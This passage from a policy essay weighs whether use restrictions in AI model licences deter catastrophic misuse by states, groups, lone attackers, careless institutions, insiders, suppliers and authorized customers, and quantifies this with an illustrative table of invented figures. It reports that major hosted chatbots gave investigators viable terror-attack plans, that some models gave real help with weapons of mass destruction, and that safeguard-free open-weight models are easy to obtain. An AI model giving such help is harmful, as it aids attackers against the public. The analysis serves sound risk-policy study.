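Plenty of evidence supports the third premise, since models with their safeguards removed are easy to download. Attackers may lose little capability by using one. According to Zhang, OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below its leading hosted model on a test of practical biological knowledge.

Specialised biology software has even fewer controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology, of which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

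Hosted models haven't been a dependable barrier either. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) says the US Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all given its investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models about weapons of mass destruction. Bergen reports that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory skill and luck.

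The third premise could still fail if an attack required the best hosted model and the provider reliably refused to help. That would make the public safer, but it wouldn't strengthen the case for licences, because the refusal would block attackers rather than deter them.

The fourth premise follows from Becker's formula, but the decoy-website experiments complicate it. Reminding men of existing law stopped some of them, although the warning added no penalty. A ban could do the same for a person who had not thought about the consequences, but somebody planning a mass killing already knows it is illegal.

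### Accidents and reckless research

The case for licences is much stronger if respectable institutions are a serious danger. In August 2026 Stanford scientists announced that they had made 16 new viruses designed by an AI program. The viruses were harmless to people and might be useful for killing bacteria. Work like this still needs special laboratories, so the people best able to do it have employers, grants and safety committees.

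A virus that escaped from a reputable laboratory could spread as far as one that a terrorist released. Many scientists think the influenza pandemic of 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely matched strains from around 1950. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. If much of the risk comes from legitimate research, a ban in a licence could prevent a good deal of harm, because a university will usually stop a forbidden project once someone points out the licence term.

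Dangerous research often breaks no licence. Meta's policy forbids developing illegal weapons, but a team that handles its samples carelessly while designing a vaccine does not break that rule. To prevent such accidents, a licence would have to name the risky experiments it forbids or require an independent safety review, much as Amazon requires human oversight when companies use Ergo for medical decisions. It would also have to apply to the specialised tools that biologists use, as well as to general chatbots.

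Scientists might still learn something new from a clear licence term. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with people from more than 30 academic institutes in Switzerland, only one of which reportedly had specific guidelines for responsible behaviour. The participants relied on biosafety rules, which cover many of the same issues but deal mainly with accidents.

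*Unmet Expectations*, a survey of life scientists at a major research institution, also lists the danger that published research can make it easier for others to cause harm. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, examined this danger for a Swiss government laboratory. Its scientists took a program that designed safe drugs and rewarded it for finding toxic chemicals, and within hours it produced thousands of candidates. Many would probably have been impossible to make or too unstable to use.

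The company used its own software, so it needed nobody's permission. If the software had belonged to a developer that forbade weapons research, a cautious company would have asked for an exemption or given up. That would have kept both a dangerous method and a useful warning out of print. The licence would have deterred people who were trying to reduce the risk, just as use restrictions have apparently deterred some researchers who test chatbots.

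### Insiders

An insider seems much easier to deter than a cult. If Ivins did send the letters, the sender had a salary, a security clearance and a workplace with locks and records. Participants in the Swiss discussions called the letters the only large-scale misuse of research so far. An employee with the same plans today might well use AI through the laboratory's account, and would have reason to fear what its records showed.

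But someone in that position already risks execution or life in prison. The FBI took nearly seven years to settle on Ivins, so the chance of punishment may have seemed small, but an AI company would hardly have been quicker. An insider can also use a private laptop and an open-weight model, just as a student can.

A licence could deter an insider indirectly, through their employer. If the terms required laboratories to record and review sensitive uses, a colleague might notice something wrong months before an attack. The insider would then be more afraid of getting caught, although they would fear prison rather than a lawsuit over the licence. The terms themselves would have more influence on lesser misconduct, such as running an experiment without the safety committee's approval, where the worst likely outcome is losing the job or access to the model.

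### Suppliers and helpers

Attackers seldom do everything themselves. Robert Trager and Dessislava Zagorcheva argued in *Deterring Terrorism* (2006) that the people who finance, supply or shelter terrorists are often less committed than the attackers and have more to lose. A complicated attack takes a long time to prepare, so these helpers have many chances to drop out.

Trager and Zagorcheva thought even committed groups would hold back if an attack threatened their political aims. Their example was the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a separatist movement in the southern Philippines that wanted a settlement with the government and had reason to keep its distance from more violent groups. An AI developer has no comparable power over a group's political aims, but it can threaten some of the people who help such groups.

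With AI, the helpers include companies that host models, rent out computers or adapt a model for a customer. They can lose contracts and lawsuits, and flow-down clauses already bind some of them on paper. A cloud company that feared losing its right to offer a popular model might look more closely at a suspicious customer, and thereby hinder an attacker who had never read the licence.

Deterring one helper stops an attacker only if the attacker can't easily find another. Suppose ten companies could each supply the model, and fear of the licensor would make each refuse with 90% probability, independently of the others. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the attacker would find a willing supplier in nearly two cases out of three. An attacker who already has the weights on a suitable computer doesn't need any of these companies.

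Physical supplies are harder to replace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes screening synthetic DNA orders as a way to keep malicious people from getting the material for a biological weapon. DNA companies are identifiable and have reputations to protect, so Trager and Zagorcheva's argument applies well to them. But the duty to screen comes from governments and industry agreements, and an AI model's licence doesn't bind a DNA company that has never used the model.

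Suppliers may also not know whom they are helping. Aum Shinrikyo bought chemicals and equipment through front companies, so threatening its suppliers would have helped only if it had made them check their customers more carefully.

Other helpers are as committed as the attackers, and a licensor has no penalty that would matter to a trainer in a militant camp. Islamic State members trained Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, in AI in person, and former Boko Haram members told Juelich that the group had been using it for years. According to Bergen, they used it to plan attacks and design explosives, though not for weapons of mass destruction. Kempkey and colleagues expect fighters to keep passing on practical skills that people learn in wars and can't get from a manual.

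### Customers who do harm with permission

Many of the actors who could cause very large damage are authorized to use the model. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) sorts AI crises partly by legitimacy, meaning whether the actor "is authorized to use the capability for this purpose", and treats this as separate from whether anyone intended the outcome. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, counts both malicious people and failures of AI systems among the possible causes of mass harm.

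Suppose an electricity company ignores its engineers' doubts, puts an AI model in charge of its grid, and causes a regional blackout lasting several days. The damage could easily exceed a billion dollars without any terrorist being involved. Failures of ordinary software have already cost more. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost the largest American companies an estimated 5.4 billion dollars.

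An electricity company is about as easy to deter as any actor, and Meta's Llama 2 policy already has a ban that covers this case.

The company would probably choose another model whose terms allow the work. That could prevent a disaster if the second developer had tested its model for use on a grid. Otherwise the company would run the same risk with a different supplier, so a ban that covers only some of the available models mainly affects which developer gets the business.

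If the terms permit a use, there is no breach to punish. For example, if a government used a model for mass surveillance under a contract that allows "all lawful uses", the supplier would have nothing to enforce. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that suppliers can struggle to keep a stricter term once a powerful customer objects. This kind of harm is therefore a good reason to write bans for companies, but a weak reason to expect much from the bans that governments have agreed to.

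### How much of the risk a licence could remove

The sceptical argument is partly about quantities, since its premise concerns "most" of the risk and its conclusion is that licences "barely" reduce it. The table below shows how these quantities combine, using invented figures. The "deterred" column is the share of each actor's risk that the licence removes. The last two columns raise careless institutions' share of the risk to 40% and scale the other shares down in proportion.

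| Source of misuse | Share of risk | Deterred | Reduction in total risk | Share with more careless institutions | Reduction in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | 40% | 0% | 0 | 26.7% | 0 |
| Groups | 30% | 1% | 0.3% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Lone attackers | 20% | 2% | 0.4% | 13.3% | 0.3% |
| Careless institutions | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 40% | 12.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 3.7% | 100% | about 12.5% |

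The shares cover only misuse by people, because harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative leaves no misuser to deter.

In the first case the sceptics are nearly right, since licence restrictions reduce the risk by only 3.7%. Careless institutions account for three of those 3.7 percentage points, although they cause only a tenth of the risk. Doubling the deterred share of groups and of lone attackers would raise the reduction to only 4.4%. Doubling the careless institutions' share of the risk, from 10% to 20%, would raise it to 6.6%, and each further ten points of risk from those institutions would add about 2.9 points.

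How much of the risk comes from actors who would heed a licence depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. If the threshold is a billion dollars in damage, reckless companies could plausibly account for 40% of the risk. If it is a pandemic that kills millions, companies probably account for less, and people who deliberately combine dangerous traits in a virus for more. The state programmes' share is harder to judge because much of the evidence is secret.

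The 30% figure for careless institutions may also be too high, because it is right only if institutions that obey the ban give up the dangerous project. If half the deterred projects went ahead on a model with weaker terms, the effective figure would fall to 15%, and the total reduction would fall to 2.2% in the first case and 6.5% in the second. Such models are easy to find now that fewer open-weight licences contain use restrictions.

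Even a small percentage can matter when the expected harm is large. In Righetti's scenario with more capable AI, lone attackers account for about 14,000 expected deaths a year. If a licence deterred 2% of that risk, it would prevent 280 deaths a year on average. The ban would add only a few lines of text, though it could also discourage some lawful research. But the 2% is a guess, and the evidence on people who intend mass harm is equally consistent with zero.
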